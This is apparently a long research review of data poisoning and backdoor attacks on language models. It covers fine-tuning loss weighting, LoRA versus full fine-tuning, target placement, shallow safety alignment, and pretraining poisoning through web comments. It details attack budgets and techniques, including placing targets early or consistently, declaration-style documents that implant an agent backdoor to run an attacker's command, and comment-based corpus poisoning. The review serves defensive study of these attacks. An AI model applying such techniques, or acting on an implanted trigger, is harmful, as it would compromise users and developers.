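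In a larger study, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) varied the weights of both prompts and responses in the loss. They fine-tuned five models on three datasets, setting each weight to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which produced 525 trained models. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, completion-only loss never had the best average score, and full-token loss had it only once. The best setting improved on completion-only loss by 6.55% on average.

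That figure is probably too optimistic, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best of 35 settings after seeing the scores. The gain was under 3% in more than half of the combinations. Several settings were also nearly equivalent to completion-only loss, so one of them could easily beat it by chance. Their formula divides by the number of counted tokens instead of the sum of the weights, so lowering the response weight from 1 to 0.4 with the prompts masked shrinks every gradient by the same factor, which an adaptive optimizer would largely cancel.

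These studies suggest that a moderate prompt weight usually does little harm to ordinary performance and sometimes improves it. Neither used poisoned data, and *PoisonForge* tested only weights of zero and one, so it is still unknown whether a weight of 0.24, for example, would weaken an attack as much as full-token loss does.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The largest difference in *PoisonForge* was between LoRA and full fine-tuning, a choice that does not affect the target's share of the loss. On the same three models, the mean attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Applying LoRA to more of the network raised the mean only to 44.1%.

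Sun and colleagues attribute this to another kind of dilution, in which full fine-tuning spreads the poison's effect over all the weights while LoRA concentrates it in a few directions. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA (0.0001) than for full fine-tuning (0.00001). This is a serious confounder, because Souly and colleagues had found that a higher learning rate greatly reduces the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

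The gap in learning rates is normal practice. LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, according to the *lora primer* in the documentation of Thinking Machines, an AI company. The company's *LoRA Without Regret* compares the best rates for the two methods experimentally. Equal rates would therefore not have been a fair test either. A fair test would try several rates for each method and compare runs that learned the clean tasks equally well.

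Untuned settings have been a problem in other LoRA comparisons. Earlier papers often reported improvements under fixed or narrowly tuned settings, so *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluates nine LoRA variants against plain LoRA, searching over learning rate, batch size, rank and training time.

Sun and colleagues point out that both methods left benchmark scores about the same, but this does not show that the methods had trained the models equally. Over three models and three general benchmarks, scores moved by an average of 0.8 percentage points with LoRA and 0.4 with full fine-tuning. These changes are tiny, but they are consistent with full fine-tuning having changed the models less. Also, the benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so a model could keep its scores without having learned much from the fine-tuning data.

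Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*. They fine-tuned BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, on six tasks with two possible labels each. On most tasks, LoRA resisted a triggered backdoor better than full fine-tuning did, by up to 30%, and on one the two methods did about equally well. They too used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning.

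Training time might explain why the two studies disagree. The *PoisonForge* models saw about 6,000 examples in total, counting repeats. Liang and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps in batches of eight, or as many as 80,000 examples. Fully fine-tuned models with a low learning rate may have trained long enough to learn the backdoor in their experiments but not in *PoisonForge*. LoRA rank might also explain the difference. *PoisonForge* used a rank of 64, while Liang and colleagues used 8 by default and found that higher ranks made models more vulnerable to backdoors. But the tasks are so different that both explanations are only guesses.

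### Equal shares with unequal results

The choice of task and entity also had large effects in *PoisonForge*. With ten poisoned examples and nominally 500-word responses, mean ASR was 38.8% for poems written from a title, 22.0% for stories that expand a short summary and 12.3% for stories built around given facts. The prompts differ in length, but completion-only loss gives them no weight, so longer prompts can't have diluted the target.

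Sun and colleagues suggest that a task is easier to poison when it leaves the model more freedom. A model writing a story from a three-word title can include almost anything, whereas a list of facts determines much of the story. They had another model rate how much freedom each of four tasks allowed, and the tasks with higher ratings tended to have higher attack success rates. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible.

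The type of entity mattered even more when any member of a category counted as a success. With five mentions per response, ASR was 77.9% for years and 12.7% for singers. The ten poisoned examples about years contained seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 on average. They had apparently learned to mention years in general. With singers, they mostly repeated the two or three names from the training examples.

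The way the researchers counted successes could explain part of this gap. They searched for any year from 1970 to 2025, which will include some years that a story would have mentioned anyway. They checked that unpoisoned models did not mention the entities on ordinary tasks, but stories might be more likely to include a date than answers to those tasks. But counting errors are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

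Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack, attack success rate had a rank correlation of −0.43 with response length and 0.30 with the number of mentions. After controlling for the other variables, task became the strongest predictor, at 0.46, followed by length at −0.40 and mentions at 0.37. Model size had almost no effect. The target's share of the loss is therefore not enough to predict attack success in this benchmark, because it leaves out the task.

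### Many short examples or a few long ones

A more general question is whether models learn more from a fixed amount of training text when it is split into many short examples or a few long ones. Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) tested this with harmless data on four small models in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*. For the task of detecting gender bias in text, they compared two training sets of about 11,560 tokens each. Mean accuracy was 27.8% with 171 examples averaging 67.6 tokens, and 29.4% with 455 examples averaging 25.4 tokens.

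Lagasse and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data matters as well as its total size, but their scaling law can't represent this. It predicts accuracy from the size of the model and the "volume" of the data, which is the number of examples multiplied by their average length. As they acknowledge, that product is the total number of tokens, so for a given model the formula predicts the same accuracy for two datasets with the same number of tokens unless its constants change.

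The difference of 1.6 percentage points is also weak evidence. About four-fifths of the texts in the bias dataset belong to one class, so a model that always chose that class would presumably score around 80%, and models that scored below 30% had not usefully learned the task. The researchers selected the longest or shortest texts from the same collection, and long texts may differ from short ones in content and difficulty.

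A second test used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy was 33% with fewer, longer examples and 34% with more, shorter ones. The token budgets in this test may not have been equal. Multiplying the reported averages gives about 2,350 tokens for the longer examples and 1,720 for the shorter ones, although the paper lists a volume of more than 11,500 for both.

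## Does it matter where in the response the target sits?

The usual averaging rules ignore position, so a target has the same weight in the loss at the start of a response as at the end. If moving the target changes the attack success rate, its share of the loss doesn't fully determine the dose. Sun and colleagues moved the target in a follow-up to their experiments on response length and found a large effect on the success rate. They emphasize early placement, but late placement also strengthened the attack. Putting the target in the same part of every response may therefore matter as much as putting it early.

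### Moving the entity within the response

The follow-up used one model, Qwen-2-7B, and the poem task. Each of the ten poisoned responses was supposed to mention a fixed entity once. The entity was a year in half of the runs and a Central American country in the rest. The model that wrote the poisoned responses could put the entity anywhere, had to put it in the first fifth of the text, or had to put it in the last fifth. The two entities, three position rules and three nominal lengths made 18 training runs. The table shows their ASRs.

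| Entity | Nominal length | Anywhere | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 100 words | 35.1% | 48.6% | 54.0% |
| Year | 500 words | 4.4% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| Year | 1,000 words | 13.2% | 45.6% | 32.2% |
| Country | 100 words | 35.3% | 39.8% | 36.0% |
| Country | 500 words | 16.9% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| Country | 1,000 words | 15.4% | 55.6% | 43.8% |

In 1,000-word responses, placing the entity in the first fifth more than tripled ASR for both entities. Sun and colleagues conclude that "position-dependent dilution" is the main reason longer responses weaken the attack. The term is confusing because moving a word does not change its share of the response.

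The results also count against the idea that extra text weakens the attack by lowering the entity's share of the loss. With the entity in the first fifth of the response, the average ASR over the two entities was 44% at 100 words, 44% at 500 and 51% at 1,000, even though its share of the loss fell as responses grew longer. Length reduced ASR mainly when the entity could appear anywhere, which suggests that long responses weaken the attack because the target's position varies more.

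### Early placement or consistent placement?

Placing the target in the last fifth of the response beat free placement in all six comparisons, by an average of 18 percentage points. Placing it in the first fifth beat free placement by 26 points, so late placement produced about two-thirds of the gain from early placement.

The evidence that placing the target early works better than placing it late is weaker. The first fifth did better than the last in five of six comparisons, by 8 points on average. A paired t-test on the six rows gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the last fifth against free placement, but 0.06 for the first fifth against the last. The rows share a model and a task, so these values are only a rough guide.

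Consistent placement could help by reducing conflict between training examples. Wherever the entity does not appear, the training text continues with some other word, which pushes the entity's score down a little. Under free placement, the entity may appear in the opening lines of one poem while the other nine have similar opening lines without it, so their gradients conflict. When all ten poems have the entity near the start, or all near the end, the gradients add up. The model can't predict exactly how long its response will be, but the wording of a poem's closing lines often indicates that the poem is ending.

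Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. A run with the entity always in the middle fifth would test it, because that placement is consistent without being early. If that run did no better than free placement, the advantage of placing the entity at either end of a response would need another explanation.

### Did the poisoned responses differ only in placement?

The generating model was instructed to mention the entity exactly once under every placement rule and to delete any extra mentions. But the model apparently wrote a separate set of responses for each rule, so the sets may differ in other ways. The published figures on how often the entity appears are for the trained models' outputs, and they give some reason for doubt.

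When the year could appear anywhere in the training responses, successful outputs contained it 10.8 times per 1,000 words after training on short responses, 2.5 times after medium ones and 3.5 times after long ones. When it was confined to the start or the end of the response, outputs contained it 8 to 15 times per 1,000 words at every length. At the medium length, that is one mention per 400 words with free placement and one per 67 to 125 words with fixed placement, so models trained on fixed placement must have repeated the year several times or written much shorter texts.

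Sun and colleagues take the low density under free placement as further evidence of dilution. It could also mean that the poisoned responses in the other sets contained extra mentions or were shorter, both of which were associated with a higher ASR in the main experiments. Counting the words and mentions in the poisoned files would settle which explanation is right.

For the year, the short responses allow the fairest comparison because the densities were similar under all three rules. In those responses, early placement raised ASR by 14 points and late placement by 19. For the country, early placement raised ASR by only 5 points at the same length, and late placement by 1 point. If placement has an effect of its own, it may be much smaller than the results for long responses suggest.

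The trained models also followed the placement rules only loosely. The first mention came, on average, between 23% and 38% of the way through the output in models trained to put it in the first fifth, and between 54% and 70% in models trained to put it in the last fifth. A model that always followed the rule would average at most 20% in the first case and at least 80% in the second.

All 18 runs used a single sample of training data. If the unusually low 4.4% for the year with free placement is due to chance, the gains measured at that length are overstated. A later study of the same kind of attack, *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), found that attacks whose entity was a place reached an ASR of 60% in 2 of 9 models with one training seed and in 4 of 9 with another.

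### Safety training and the first few tokens

The idea that a behavior depends more on early tokens than on later ones comes mostly from research on safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each token of a harmful answer, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

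A small change at the start can be enough because the probability of a whole response is a product:

p(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂ | x, h₁) · … · p(hₙ | x, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁),

where x is the request and h₁ to hₙ are the tokens of a harmful answer. If training lowers the first factor to nearly zero, the whole product is nearly zero, even if the other factors stay as they were in the base model.

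Qi and colleagues tested how much the first words of a response affect whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 requests in a benchmark. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. The safety-trained version gave almost no harmful answers by default. When the researchers started its response with five tokens of a harmful answer, 42% of its outputs were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57% were.

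They attribute this to the training data. People who write example responses don't start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for how it would continue after one.

Early and consistent placement coincide in this data too. The safety-trained Llama model began 96% of its responses to the benchmark with one of two stock phrases. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that refusals typically begin within the first 20 tokens. We therefore can't tell from ordinary safety data whether refusals are easy to learn because they come first or because they always come in the same place and in much the same words.

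Qi and colleagues partly separated the two by changing the data. They trained the Llama model on refusals to 256 harmful requests, placing the refusal at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. With a five-token harmful opening, the rate of harmful outputs fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with a 40-token opening it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model had learned to refuse at many different positions. The cue was probably the harmful text just before the refusal. If so, the target's location can vary as long as its context is consistent.

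The order of training also affects how far into a response safety training has an effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowers the log probability of each token in an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged one. This means the geometric mean of the token probabilities fell by a factor of about 27 with the standard method and about 8,100 with the staged one.

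### Early tokens in poisoned fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also trained the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful outputs rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. At the start of training, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first few response tokens, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed the most.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to showing cause and effect, the researchers penalized the model for moving away from its original predictions. A weak penalty at every position hardly helped, and the harmful-output rate still reached 86.2%. Strengthening the penalty at only the first five tokens cut the rate to 4.6%. For a backdoor that makes the model comply when a trigger is present, the same change reduced the attack success rate from 74.4% to 10.9%. The training data was identical, so the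 difference must come from what the model could learn at those five positions. None of the settings they compared applied the strong penalty only to later tokens, so restricting changes elsewhere in the response might also have worked.

The result agrees with the "Sure" backdoor of Tan and colleagues, in which a one-word response was enough to make models answer harmful requests. In both cases the original model could already write the rest of the answer, and the poison only had to change the beginning.

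The choice of tokens may matter apart from their position. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified 50 tokens that safety training makes more likely in responses to harmful requests, averaged over all positions. Raising these tokens' scores at every step in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B cut harmful outputs from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had little effect. Blocking the 50 tokens increased harmful outputs only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways to avoid a harmful answer. During fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, the model's confidence in these tokens fell as its safety did. Because the intervention covered every position, it can't show that early positions matter more than later ones.

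### The argument from autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why safety training mainly changes the early tokens. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the text before it. Once a response has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict how it will continue, so it learns little from the later tokens.

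They call this property autoregressive consistency. Formally, for any small ε there is a position t_c after which the base model always gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. The argument has four steps.

It begins with how the probabilities respond to the scores that produce them. If p is the vector of next-token probabilities, the derivatives form the matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries is at most the sum of its diagonal, which is 1 − Σpᵢ². When one token has a probability above 1 − ε,

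‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε.

If the model is nearly certain of the next token, small changes in the scores hardly affect the probabilities.

The model's weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights, the probabilities at late positions respond to the weights with a strength below C√(2ε), which is about 0.14C for ε = 0.01.

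The third step turns this into a limit on the loss gradient. Because the loss is a logarithm, the size of its gradient is the size of the probability's gradient divided by the probability. Each late token therefore contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). The gradient formula given earlier for the training loss implies a tighter limit of √2·ε·C, or about 0.014C for ε = 0.01. Lyu and colleagues derive a similar limit for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

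The final step extends the result from one update to many. Each update changes the late predictions slightly, so the model remains consistent with a slightly larger ε, and the same limits apply to the next update. If the learning rate is small enough, the late predictions are still close to the base model's when training ends.

### How well the argument fits the evidence

Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of response, the probability of the correct token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off at around 0.5, while the proof assumes values close to one. They describe the result as a weaker form of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many continuations are possible.

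The difference matters because, at a probability of 0.5, late tokens would still receive half the maximum push on average. One refusal by the safety-trained Llama model was 325 tokens long. In a refusal of that length, the first five tokens could supply a total push of at most 5, while the other 320 would supply about 160. Measured by push size, the early tokens would account for only about 3% of the training signal.

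The proof also limits how far training can move the weights, because the permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows. It assumes without proof that the model learns to refuse in the early tokens. If the late predictions may move by at most 0.05, and the early scores are no more sensitive to the weights than the late ones, then no early probability can change by more than about 0.16. That is too little to turn a model that usually complies into one that refuses. The theorem describes a real tendency, but it doesn't prove that successful safety training has to be shallow.

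Agreement between examples could explain the rest. Refusals nearly all open with the same few words, so the gradients from their first tokens point in similar directions and add up. The wording of later sentences varies with the request, so their gradients partly cancel. The same mechanism may favor consistent placement in *PoisonForge*. Comparing the directions of the gradients at each position, as well as their sizes, would test this explanation.

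Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that later tokens are harder to train because predicting them depends on longer chains of earlier text, which weakens the training signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 early in the response to about 0.5 later.

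Both accounts predict that decline, but they differ on surprising tokens that come late. If late positions are hard to train, a model should learn little from these tokens even though it predicts them badly. If a model learns little from late tokens only because it already predicts them well, it should learn the surprising ones quite well. The successful training on refusals that begin up to 100 tokens into a response favors the second account. The strong effect of late placement in *PoisonForge* does too, although the possible extra mentions weaken that evidence.

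### Ordinary fine-tuning that erodes refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model refuse less. Such data contains no poisoned examples or target tokens, so any measure of dose based on poison would be zero. In tests by Qi and colleagues, training the safety-trained Llama model to summarize chat conversations raised its rate of harmful outputs from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten gradient steps, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% by the end.

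They suggest that the first response tokens are responsible. The Llama model tends to open its reply to an ordinary request with a friendly phrase, while the fine-tuning examples go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the opening tokens. These gradients may also disrupt the model's tendency to open replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

If so, smaller early steps should help. In training on conversations, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps reduced the harmful-output rate from 23.4% to 3.8%. Without that gradual increase, the penalty focused on early tokens left the rate at 23.1%. The size of the steps therefore matters, as well as which tokens cause them. The penalty's weak result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the penalty has no effect until the model has begun to change, and by then a few large steps may have done the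 damage.

The effect also varies by model and task. With the same conversation data, the rate in Gemma-1.1-7B-IT rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on math problems considerably weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that harmful compliance sometimes levels off after only 100 harmless examples. It argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs it toward refusal, and it favors this explanation over several others, including a few unusual examples with conflicting gradients and overly aggressive training settings. Large gradients at the opening tokens could start this disruption, so more than one explanation could be true.

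### Behaviors that appear late or have to last

Refusing is unusual in that the first few words nearly determine the rest, which isn't true of many implanted behaviors. The hidden tool call studied by Pallakonda and colleagues comes after the agent has begun the user's task, so the response can open normally. A model that has learned to mention a country in the last lines of a poem also departs from its usual text long after the opening. For such behaviors, the important tokens are the ones where the model switches from its usual text to the implanted behavior.

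Research on safety training offers some support for this view. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The difference between the trained and untrained models is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. Later positions can also hold useful information about safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply partway through a response. The model's internal states at those tokens separate harmful from harmless text more clearly the longer the response has run. A safe opening also doesn't guarantee a safe response. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites fine-tuning that teaches models to refuse first and then comply.

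A behavior is also harder to sustain through a long response. If a backdoored model that has started writing in German continues in German with probability q at each token, the chance that the German lasts for n tokens is qⁿ. Over 300 tokens, the length of the German passages in the Pythia experiments, that chance is 22% if q is 0.995 and 74% if q is 0.999. The tokens of a real response aren't independent, but small failure rates still accumulate.

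The training signal for correcting such failures is weak. When the correct token already has a probability of 0.995, the gradient on its score has a magnitude of only 0.005. Each later token can therefore add little to training, even though these tokens affect whether the behavior lasts to the end of the response. An attacker who wants a brief change at the start of a response may need only a few target tokens per example, while one who wants the change to last may need many. An ASR based on the first sentence of each output would not distinguish a brief change from a lasting one.

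## What changes in long documents and pretraining corpora?

Pretraining has no prompt to mask, so the harmless text around the poison also counts in the loss. This text does not necessarily dilute the poison, because developers usually pack pretraining text into sequences of equal length. In the pretraining runs of Hu and colleagues, a batch holds about 786,000 tokens, so a 50-token passage has 0.006% of the weight in its training step whether its page has 100 tokens or 10,000. The rest of the page still affects what the model reads before the passage and how far into the context window the passage comes.

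### From a web comment to a training corpus

An attacker who owns no websites can still post comments on other people's. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such comments would reach a model's training data. Their comments were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages, then ran the pages through the public filtering tools behind Dolma 3, an open corpus.

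The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The filters removed pages with comments at the highest rate. Only 28.8% of these pages passed rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4% of those passed the English-language checks, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier, which left about 5.5% overall. The poison itself made little difference, since pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate (7.2%).

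If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus has to target n/p pages on average. For the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, that is about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments, so the attacker posts only about 6,300 comments. Both figures describe the same attack, so anyone estimating the attacker's effort has to specify whether they are counting attempts, posts or documents in the final corpus.

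The budget depends even more on whether the dose is measured in documents or tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, whereas 250 comments contain only 12,500. Graf and colleagues assume that the effect depends on the number of documents. If it depends on the number of tokens instead, the attacker needs 8,400 comments in the corpus and has to target about 6.5 million pages.

Both budgets also hold only if developers leave the text unchanged. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore multiply the budget by about 1.5 for a false claim and by about 80 for gibberish. Advertisements would not help the attacker at any budget. The researchers found no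 text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in saved pages, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

### How much of the effect survived instruction tuning

To see what the comments would do to a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on 40 tokens per weight. The poison favored one company or brand over a competitor, with no trigger. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to new statements favoring the attacker's choice than to the same statements with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added at three token poison rates, before and after instruction tuning (clean supervised fine-tuning).

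| Weights | 0.001%, before | 0.01%, before | 0.1%, before | 0.001%, after | 0.01%, after | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

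At the lowest rate, the effect before tuning was almost four times as large in the largest model as in the smallest. But the largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, so the same rate gave it 20 times as much poison. Comparing similar amounts of poison removes most of the difference. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% were both trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and the effects were 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, the effects were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In another pair, with 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, the effects differed more (16.0 and 11.2 points). Model size also varies in these comparisons, but on the whole they fit the earlier evidence that the amount of poison predicts its effect better than the rate does.

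The poison was also repetitive, because each run used only 40 different question-and-answer pairs. At 50 tokens per pair, the smallest model trained on each pair about 13 times at the lowest rate, and the largest trained on each about 26,000 times at the highest. Removing duplicate pages would not catch these copies if each was on a different page, but removing duplicate passages might.

Instruction tuning erased most of the effect, especially in larger models. At a rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in the dose barely changed what remained. Effects of two or three points may be noise, because the test had only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of names. The dose, which predicted the effect after pretraining, was therefore a poor predictor of the effect after instruction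 tuning.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues tried to implant an action instead of a preference. They wanted an AI agent that works through a computer's command line to download and run an attacker's program when it encountered the trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned the models into agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

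The poison took two forms. Demonstrations were conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the harmful command. Declarations were ordinary technical documents, such as changelogs, that mentioned in passing that the trigger calls for the command. The more successful trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer. When each form made up 0.1% of the tokens, the attack success rate for the largest agent was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations.

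These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. On single attempts, the rates were 50.9% and 0.1%. An attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger would care more about the 32-attempt measure, but the gap is large on both.

Equal token totals don't guarantee equal numbers of documents. Hu and colleagues generated each document from one of 10,000 topics and a writing style, with 50 styles for declarations and 20 for demonstrations. If they used each combination once, there were 500,000 declarations and 200,000 demonstrations. This difference probably doesn't explain why declarations worked better. With a rarer trigger, 50,000 declarations gave a model with 1.7 billion weights an ASR of 20.8% in a single run, while the full dose of demonstrations never succeeded on that model.

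They suggest that declarations teach the model a fact, which it can apply in any setting, whereas demonstrations teach a way of responding that later clean conversations overwrite. The format could also explain the difference, because the demonstrations used 32 public conversation formats but deliberately left out the agent's own, which an attacker would not know. Whatever the reason, the content of the poison mattered far more here than the unit used to count it.

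The attack success rate in these experiments rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for declarations with the file-path trigger, although every size trained on the same amount of poison. In the experiments on comments, larger models retained less of the effect. One plausible reason for the difference is that clean instruction data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can pull a general preference back toward neutral, but rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

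### Similar token totals in different numbers of documents

Hu and colleagues also reduced the dose, using declarations and the rarer trigger in single runs of the largest model. After all the training, the ASR was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The last two figures represent only 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, so the difference between them means little. However, the agent never produced the command without the trigger. In five other runs, across model sizes and both triggers, 250 documents had no effect on the finished agent.

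Their 2,500 documents averaged about 200 tokens each, or about half a million in total, which is close to the total for the 250 much longer documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The largest model that trained on comments also received about half a million poisoned tokens at the lowest rate. The table compares these runs.

| Implanted behavior | Poisoned texts | Tokens in each | Total tokens | Effect |
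|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 1,680 | 420,000 | perplexity rises by more than 200 |
| Harmful command from an agent | 2,500 | 200 | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 attempts each |
| Preference for a brand | about 10,400 | 50 | 520,000 | 11.2 points, or 2.3 after instruction tuning |
| Harmful command from an agent | 250 | 200 | 50,000 | none |

The first and last rows have the same number of documents, and only the one with longer documents shows an effect. This comparison can't establish whether documents or tokens are the right unit, because other differences between the experiments could also explain the result. Any gibberish counts in the gibberish test, while the agent has to produce a particular command. The gibberish test also took place during pretraining, whereas the agents had gone through three more stages of clean training.

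### Text later in the context window

A comment usually follows the article it responds to, and packing can push it further into the context window. Research on memorization suggests that the comment's position in the window could matter. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from old books. Some book passages, each 8,192 tokens long, appeared once and others up to 128 times. The researchers gave the models 500 tokens from a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. They used Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original wording reappears in the same order. The score is about 0.18 for unrelated texts and 1 for an exact copy.

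When the 500 tokens came from the start of a passage that had appeared 128 times, the score was 0.74 for the smallest model and 0.97 for the largest. The score dropped sharply when the tokens came from further into the passage. In one example from the smallest model, the continuation was nearly perfect at an offset of 0, correct for only the first few tokens at 128, and correct only in scattered fragments at 2,048. Xu and colleagues conclude that models rely on the earliest tokens in the window as anchors for recalling the rest.

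They then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of the repeated passages with unrelated text. The score for the remaining text stayed at about 0.18 even after 256 exposures, in both the smallest and the largest model, whereas text at the start of the window reached 0.99. The models had still learned something from the remaining text. In the largest, perplexity on it fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.28 for the correct token. That is too low to reproduce 500 tokens exactly, because one wrong token can change everything the model generates after it. The test may also have contributed to the low score, because it put the text at the start of the model's input, although in training the text had come thousands of tokens later.

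Verbatim recall is therefore only a partial proxy for an implanted behavior, because a backdoor can work without reproducing any training document. After supervised fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' largest agent responded about as often to file paths absent from the poison as to those in it (92.0% and 92.2%). The German backdoor in the Pythia experiments worked even though its trigger appeared at random positions in the training sequences. Recall is probably a better guide when the model has to reproduce a fixed string, such as a hidden tool call. None of these experiments placed poison at a chosen offset and measured the attack success rate.

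Batch size also affected recall. When Xu and colleagues quadrupled it, the smallest model's score rose by up to 0.15 for frequently repeated passages, with no extra exposures. Every run had at least 42,500 steps, so 128 copies would nearly all fall in different steps, and the number of steps containing the passage can't explain the gain. But larger batches mean fewer updates on other text between copies, which may give the model less opportunity to forget.

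### Longer passages or more repetitions

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments to vary the length and repetition of inserted text separately. The researchers inserted made-up sequences, called traps, into books so that the books' owners could later check whether a model had trained on the books. Their model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table shows how well the best test distinguished traps in the training data from similar sequences outside it, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

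| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

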